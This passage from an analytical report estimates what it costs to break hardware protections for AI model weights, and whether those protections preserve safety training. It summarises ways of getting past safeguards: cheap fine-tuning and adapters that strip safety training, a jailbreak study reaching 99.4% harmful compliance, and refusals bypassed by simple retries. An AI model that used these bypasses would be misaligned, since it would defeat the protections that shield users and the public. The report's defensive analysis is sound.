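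Liu and colleagues estimated that chips with different weights for GPT-oss 120B would cost $44.3 million, nearly five million times as much as the $9 adapter. Anyone who downloads the model can avoid that cost, so the estimates below apply only to private models, except where they concern rewriting in place.

### Spreading the cost over many copies

The formula for the average cost of attacking a device also works for altered copies:

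cost per altered copy = F/n + m

Here F is the first-break cost, n is the number of copies that follow, and m is the per-device cost of any hardware work each copy still requires. Fine-tuning adds a one-time $9 or $25, too little to matter in these examples.

The table shows F/n for three published figures. The laboratory project has two rows because its estimated cost is a range.

| First-break cost (F) | 1 copy | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
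|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000: equipment for TEE.fail | $1,000 | $10 | $0.10 |
| $450,000: laboratory rental, low estimate | $450,000 | $4,500 | $45 |
| $1.8 million: laboratory rental, high estimate | $1.8 million | $18,000 | $180 |
| $44.3 million: new chips with different weights | $44.3 million | $443,000 | $4,430 |

The $1,000 figure is too low for most attackers because it excludes the cost of their time. If an engineer spends two months on the attack at an assumed $15,000 a month, including overheads, F rises to $31,000. The cost per copy is then $31,000 for one copy and $3.10 each for 10,000.

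In the first two examples, m is close to zero once the attacker has copied the weights out, because the next person can use the copied file without a protected device. They still need a computer that can run the model, as they would for any downloaded model.

New chips are different because the attacker has to manufacture every additional copy. Liu and colleagues' design uses 13,232 square millimetres of silicon, about 19% of the area of a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Li prices a wafer from an advanced process at more than $15,000, so the silicon for each additional set would cost at least $2,800, before defects, packaging and testing. The average cost per set would be more than $7,200 at 10,000 sets, and would not fall below $2,800 at any volume.

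Rewriting in place also has a minimum cost per device. If a known attack needs one day of skilled work on each machine, at about $700 a day, and the first-break cost F is $1,000, altering one machine would cost about $1,700. Altering 10,000 machines would cost about $7 million, or just over $700 each, because the first-break cost is spread across all the machines but the labour is repeated on each one.

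F/n can also mislead because it is an average, which no user necessarily pays. If one person spends $1.8 million extracting a model and then gives it away, the other 9,999 users pay nothing. F/n can therefore be low even if nobody is willing to pay for the first extraction. To prevent altered copies, a chip has to make F higher than any person or group would pay.

### Realistic ranges for each design

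A developer choosing a chip needs to know the whole cost of a successful attack, including labour. The estimates below all assume that each expert costs $15,000 per month, and that the attacker already has the device and wants one altered copy of a private model. The smartcard and FPGA estimates also assume that the same kind of protection guards the key to a model's weights.

| Design | Repeating a published break | Finding a new break | Confidence |
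|---|---:|---:|---|
| Certified security chip | $25,000–$55,000 | $100,000–$430,000 | Moderate |
| File decrypted at start-up, as on an FPGA | $8,000–$30,000 | $90,000–$360,000 | Moderate |
| Confidential computing on the attacker's server | $16,000–$46,000 | $90,000–$360,000 | Moderate |
| Built-in weights | None published | $50,000–$2.7 million | Low |
| Key-locked model | $8,000–$30,000 for HPNN | $15,000–$360,000 for LLA | Low |
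| Sealed enclosure for AI chips | None published | $90,000–$11 million | Very low |

Repeating a known attack on a certified chip might take one to three months and about $10,000 of equipment. NCC Group's experience suggests that two weeks is too short. Finding a new attack might take six to 24 months and roughly $10,000 to $70,000 of equipment. The time range is based on Tarnovsky's work on an Infineon chip, which took at least six months, and Roche's project, which lasted two years, with pauses.

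The ranges for start-up decryption and confidential computing both assume that a new break takes six to 24 months. Repeating Starbleed should be easier because it works through ordinary digital connections, so the estimate for it is two weeks to two months. Repeating TEE.fail involves more delicate hardware, so the estimate is one to three months. A capable hobbyist who works for nothing might pay only the $1,000 for equipment. The estimate for confidential computing also excludes the cost of getting into a guarded data centre, which could easily be more than the cost of the attack itself.

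Finding a new flaw costs about the same for all three. This is partly because the estimates use the same labour assumption, but the published histories of the three also don't support a large difference. For a developer, it matters more whether a published attack still works. If it does, the added cost may be a tenth of what the first researchers spent.

Li claims that extracting built-in weights would cost more than $50,000, which is the lower end of the range. The upper end is $1.8 million, which covers laboratory rental and ten experts for six months. A side-channel attack might cost less than $50,000. Adding random noise to the chip's power use would cost $2 to $5 per device, but nobody has measured how much it would add to an attacker's costs.

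A reasonable range for the cost of making new chips to replace built-in weights is $2 million to $44 million. The high end comes from the $44.3 million estimate for a large model on an advanced process. Li puts masks for an older process at $2 million to $3 million, so new chips for a small model that fits on one piece of silicon could cost about a fifteenth as much. If the chip accepts any adapter, however, the hardware may add almost nothing to the $9 or $25 cost of altering the model.

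Nobody can estimate with much confidence how hard the newer key lock, LLA, would be to break, because its designers tested it for only two hours at a time. One expert might break it in a month, or several might still fail after two years. LLA could also have a fundamental weakness that its designers' tests missed, as HPNN did.

The cost range for breaking a sealed enclosure is even wider. At the low end, an expert works for six months, finds a software flaw and never touches the enclosure. At the high end, 20 experts work for two years and rent a laboratory for a full year at $10,000 a day. A flexHEG could be harder to break than anything else in the table, or it could have a mistake that costs very little to exploit.

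All these figures are for attempts that succeed. If only one project in four succeeds, attackers spend four times as much on average for each success. Not knowing beforehand which project will succeed may also deter people who could afford a guaranteed result. The cost could also be lower than estimated, because graduate students cost much less than $15,000 a month and an attacker may succeed within a week by luck. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the ones for sealed enclosures by much more.

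Altering Gemma 4 without hardware protection costs $25, so even $8,000 is more than 300 times as much. The ratio is large mainly because $25 is so little. An organised criminal group could pay $8,000 without much difficulty, and an ordinary company could pay $46,000 if it wanted the model badly enough. Protection that raised the cost into the millions would exclude far more people, but only designs with little or no public testing reach that range.

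### How AI changes the cost of a first break

Most of the estimated cost is labour, so it would fall if AI could do some of the work. The best recent evidence concerns software. In 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target, in none of the 41 cases, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average.

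Given results like these, AI is probably already lowering F for attacks on the software around a chip. Confidential computing depends on firmware, drivers and the program that loads the weights, and an enclosure depends on whatever software runs inside it. An attacker with one of the best models could get substantial help with this kind of work, much more than an attacker limited to Kimi K3.

NIST's test did not involve measuring a chip's emissions or cutting into its circuits, so it provides little direct evidence about physical attacks. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2019 work in which machine learning helped defeat established defences against side-channel attacks. That work used specialised software to analyse measurements, not a general AI model that could plan the whole attack.

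The likely effect depends on how much of F is labour. If E is the cost of equipment and laboratory time, L is the cost of labour and AI makes the experts s times as productive, then

F = E + L/s.

A two-year project like Roche's would cost $10,000 in equipment and, at the assumed rate, $360,000 in labour. If AI made the expert ten times as productive, F would fall from $370,000 to $46,000. For the most expensive project to read built-in weights, the same improvement would cut labour from $900,000 to $90,000, but the laboratory would still cost $1.8 million. The total would fall by 30%, from $2.7 million to $1.89 million. It would fall further if AI also reduced the days the attackers needed in the laboratory.

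The tenfold improvement is only an illustration. Analysis, which NCC Group ran out of time for, seems easier to speed up than physical work. Someone still has to open the device and position the probe, and the microscope still has to record each image. As AI improves, protections that force an attacker to do physical work on every chip should therefore keep more of their value than protections that rely on a flaw staying undiscovered.

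A manufacturer could use the same AI tools to examine a design before making any chips, when correcting a mistake takes some engineering time. Once the chips are on sale, it can fix a flaw in a permanent circuit only in its next product, and the old chips stay exposed. Owners may keep a chip for ten years, and attackers can keep trying the same circuit with better AI throughout that time.

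## When the added cost would protect safety training

Even if breaking a chip costs more than somebody would pay, that person goes without an unsafe model only if four premises hold:

- The model's weights are not available anywhere else.
- The chip keeps the weights secret as well as unaltered.
- No comparable model exists without the protection.
- The model behaves unsafely only if somebody changes its weights.

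Changing the weights in place is easier to prevent. Someone who wants to change the model inside a neighbour's home assistant gains nothing from altering a copy on a laptop, so the chip only has to keep its own weights unaltered. The last premise must also hold.

### Other copies of the same weights

Open-weight models fail the first premise by definition. A private model meets it only until its weights first leak, and an attacker will look for the copy that is easiest to steal. Suppose a developer supplies one model to banks in sealed enclosures and to hospitals on ordinary confidential-computing servers. The banks' enclosures don't help keep the weights secret, because an attacker can pose as a hospital and extract them from an ordinary server.

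Whether the second premise is true depends on who has the chip. A server that hides the weights from a network intruder may not hide them from an owner who uses an interposer.

### How good the substitutes are

If a free model is nearly as good as the protected one, few attackers will bother attacking the chip. The figures below show how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in 2026. They come from Epoch AI, a research group; the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026); Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

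| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---:|
| CAISI | April | Overall ability of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | Overall ability | 4 |
| AISI | July | Skill at cyberattacks | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | September | Length of the tasks a model can finish | 4.4 |
| Barry | October | Skill at cyberattacks | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December | Overall ability | 3 |

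Raschka's figure is for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. The true gap may be wider than most of these numbers. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, which are probably the fairer comparison because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

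A few months can matter. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. But Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks.

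The gap also limits what stolen weights are worth. If an open-weight model will catch up in g months and the attack takes t months, the thief's lead lasts only g − t months. With a four-month gap, repeating a published attack on an AI server in one to three months leaves a lead of one to three months. Finding a new attack takes at least six months on the earlier estimates, and by then the thief could have downloaded an equally good model. If a criminal group expected the better model to earn it an extra $10,000 a month (an invented figure), a two-month lead would be worth $20,000, which is below most of the $16,000 to $46,000 cost range for repeating a known attack.

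This calculation is less favourable to the chip once a group has a working method for breaking a particular server. The group can use the same method on each new AI model as it arrives, and each time its lead is nearly the whole gap.

The chip also achieves rather little in these examples, because the thief who gives up will soon be able to get a comparable model for free. A substitute doesn't have to be equally good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

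Some attackers would still find no substitute, because the developer may have trained its model on private data or may not have released it. Raschka points out that laboratories may reach a given score privately before publishing anything, so open-weight models probably trail the best unreleased models by longer than they trail released ones. Open-weight developers may also hold back particular skills. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. If other developers did the same for other dangerous skills, and nobody could cheaply restore them, private models that kept those skills would become more attractive targets.

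Governments could try to ban the substitutes. Mozilla writes that Washington debated banning open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. A later ban would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

### Unsafe behaviour from unchanged weights

The last premise is the weakest. A chip that protects the weights but accepts any adapter, as the HC1 does, does very little to protect safety training. Hossain and colleagues found that, across 21 models, fine-tuning all the weights on harmful examples gave an average harmful compliance score of 0.82 out of 1, while training an adapter gave 0.81. A chip can deal with this weakness by checking adapters as strictly as weights.

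Chip design can't deal with persuasion the way it deals with changes to the weights, because a language model has to accept text it has never seen. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when the researchers changed only the text it received and left the weights as Moonshot had released them.

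Some models help with little or no persuasion. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American evaluation. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times. A chip that perfectly preserved these models' weights would also preserve their willingness to help.

Hardware can help indirectly by keeping other safeguards in place. AISI notes that monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access to the model. If the weights are secret and run only with approved software, the developer can include a filter in that software that a customer can't remove without breaking the chip's security. A determined user may still get past the filter, but the developer can improve it without changing the weights.

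### Four places to run a model

The table applies the earlier cost ranges to four deployments. The assumed budgets are $1,000 and a lot of free time for a hobbyist, $50,000 for a criminal group, $1 million for a company and $50 million for a state. Each cell shows only whether the chip would stop that attacker from getting an altered copy of that model.

| Deployment | Hobbyist | Criminal group | Company | State |
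|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly downloadable weights | No | No | No | No |
| Closed weights on a customer's premises | Usually | Only if no published attack still works | Not by cost alone | No |
| Consumer device with a private built-in model | Usually | Probably | Perhaps | No |
| Developer's own data centre | Yes | Usually | Usually | Uncertain |

If a model's weights are openly downloadable, the chip can't prevent copying, whatever the attacker's budget. It can still protect the people who rely on a particular machine. For example, a pharmacy's customers benefit if an intruder can't replace the model that answers their questions about medicines, even if an altered version runs somewhere else.

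Few hobbyists could attack a server kept on a customer's premises, because few could become a customer and get one. Criminals could get one by setting up a company. A group with $50,000 could afford to repeat a published attack on confidential computing, but not to develop a new one, which would probably cost $90,000 or more. The protection therefore depends on how well the manufacturer has responded to the latest published attack, and Intel and AMD have said they will treat these physical attacks as out of scope.

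An established company could pay for either kind of attack, but it has more to lose than a criminal group because the developer could sue it and end its contract. Most companies that want to adapt a model can legally fine-tune an open-weight one, so they have little reason to steal one. A state could also pay, and it could carry out the attack openly in its own laboratory. A sealed enclosure might raise the cost to $11 million, which is a small sum for a government.

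The consumer device looks stronger because reading built-in weights off a chip may cost between $50,000 and $2.7 million. The answers in the table also assume that the device rejects unapproved adapters. If it accepts them, a hobbyist can probably change the behaviour of their own device for less than the price of the device. Popular products are also harder to protect because they have so many owners. Among a million buyers, some will run an electron microscope at work, and if one of them extracts and publishes the weights, nobody else has to extract them.

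Hardly anyone has a reason to change the weights built into a household product. A model cheap enough to put in one is small, and most attackers could download a comparable model instead. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. The attackers who would care most want control of the devices themselves. A criminal group might want to use thousands of home assistants to talk their owners into fraudulent payments, and downloading a model wouldn't give it control of those devices. Built-in weights would be a real obstacle to that group, provided that nobody can load an adapter or replace the surrounding software over the internet.

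The developer's own data centre is the safest place for a model, mostly because of its physical security and staff. Confidential computing adds protection against a hacker who has got into the network or an employee who works alone. This protection matters most here because the data centre holds unreleased models, whose theft would give the largest lead. A state is the hardest attacker to assess because it might recruit an employee or order the company to cooperate, and the price of an interposer doesn't measure the difficulty of either.

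A chip also can't block changes authorised by the company that controls it. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, which changes the weights even though the customer never sees them. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which harmful training data got past the checks on such services. The chip would treat the resulting weights as authorised.

### Training that resists removal

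A developer could avoid some of these problems by making the safety behaviour itself hard to remove. One approach is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training, then adjusts the weights so the simulated attack works less well.

Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR model that its designers had published. Their most effective attack produced a harmful compliance score of 0.76 on the TAR model, compared with 0.88 on the ordinary model. But TAR also greatly reduced performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning, where the TAR model scored about 18% before any attack and the ordinary model about 45%. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it slightly lowered the average score for one and had no effect on the others.

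Other methods did little better against a determined attacker, though some helped against a weak one. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 rounds of adjustment with 2% harmful data, a method called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could be useful for a careless developer whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it doesn't help against somebody who can train for longer. Preliminary attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion weights worked about as well as on small ones, so larger models don't seem to be inherently more resistant.

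Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found a pattern familiar from chips. Designers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of rounds of hostile fine-tuning, but other researchers defeat the best of them within several hundred.

Filtering the training data has a better record so far. It keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model instead of training the model to withhold it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small language model then restored some of the harmless ones. The strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models did as well as a model trained on unfiltered data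 in unrelated subjects, and much worse on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 rounds, more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. The attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 GPUs, or about $100 of computing at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Surviving it is impressive for a training method, given that removing ordinary safety training can cost $9, but the test doesn't show what a group with $50,000 could do.

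A filtered model can still use knowledge that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. They could prevent this with circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful subjects. But no combination of defences they tried stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

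Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. The knowledge needed for a biological weapon is fairly specialised, so a developer can remove much of it and keep a useful model. This is harder for cyberattacks, because they rely on the same programming skills that customers pay for.

Circuit breaking stopped the model from using a supplied passage until the attacker fine-tuned the model, and a chip can prevent fine-tuning. A filtered model with circuit breaking, running on a chip that keeps the weights secret and accepts only approved ones, should therefore resist the combination of fine-tuning and a supplied passage until someone breaks the chip. An attacker who broke the chip would get a model that lacked the knowledge they wanted. Nobody has tested this combination of defenses, and it would work only for private models. With an open-weight model, the training method has to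 withstand the attack without the chip's protection.

### Weights that nobody can fix

Preventing harmful changes to a model's weights can also prevent useful ones. Struppek and colleagues published their result on 9 November 2026, five days after the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released. Taalas needs about two months to turn finished weights into working cards. A company that had started building that model into chips on its release day would have received chips with a known weakness.

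Li says the main limitation of built-in weights is that the model can't be updated, and recommends them for stable products that change every one or two years, such as systems for medical diagnosis. Even a yearly update may be too slow, since Li notes that Meta replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 after three months. Li estimates that a device with a 7-billion-weight model would cost $190 to make if 100,000 were produced. Replacing all 100,000 to correct one safety flaw would cost $19 million before postage, and many owners would never send the old device back.

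Signed updates are the best option for models in rewritable memory. The chip accepts new weights only with the developer's signature, which lets the developer repair weaknesses without letting attackers introduce them. The chip also has to refuse older versions, as with Xilinx's start-up software. Anyone who stole the signing key could change every device at once, so the developer should require several people to approve each update, as IBM did after the attack on its coprocessor.

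A developer could partly repair a model with built-in weights in a similar way, by issuing a signed adapter. The adapter would use the same rewritable memory that makes an unprotected HC1 easy to change. The chip would have to run only with the latest adapter, or an attacker could undo the repair by deleting it. An adapter can correct much of a model's behaviour, but the developer would have to test that it repairs the safety training as well as full retraining would.

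Short product lives are a weaker reply. They limit how long a flawed model stays on sale, but the devices already sold still exist. A manufacturer could make devices expire, but that would harm honest owners and create waste for the sake of a model that may have free substitutes.

Locks hinder honest users even when the model needs no repair. AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models, including private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and safety research that requires access to the weights. Hossain and colleagues could run their tests only because they could download and alter 21 models. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Small projects like that would be the first to suffer if every modified model needed a company's approval.

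How much the lock restricts people's work depends on how widely it applies. A developer that locks its own private model takes nothing away from researchers, who never had the weights, and might let some of them study the model under supervision. A rule that every GPU must reject unapproved models would affect all the work that people now do with open weights.

Some owners would want a model that nobody can change. According to AISI, one advantage of open weights is that the provider can't alter or withdraw a model that people rely on. A model built into a chip offers the same stability. A hospital that has spent a year testing a diagnostic system may prefer that its behavior stay the same, but it would still need a plan in case someone finds a dangerous flaw.
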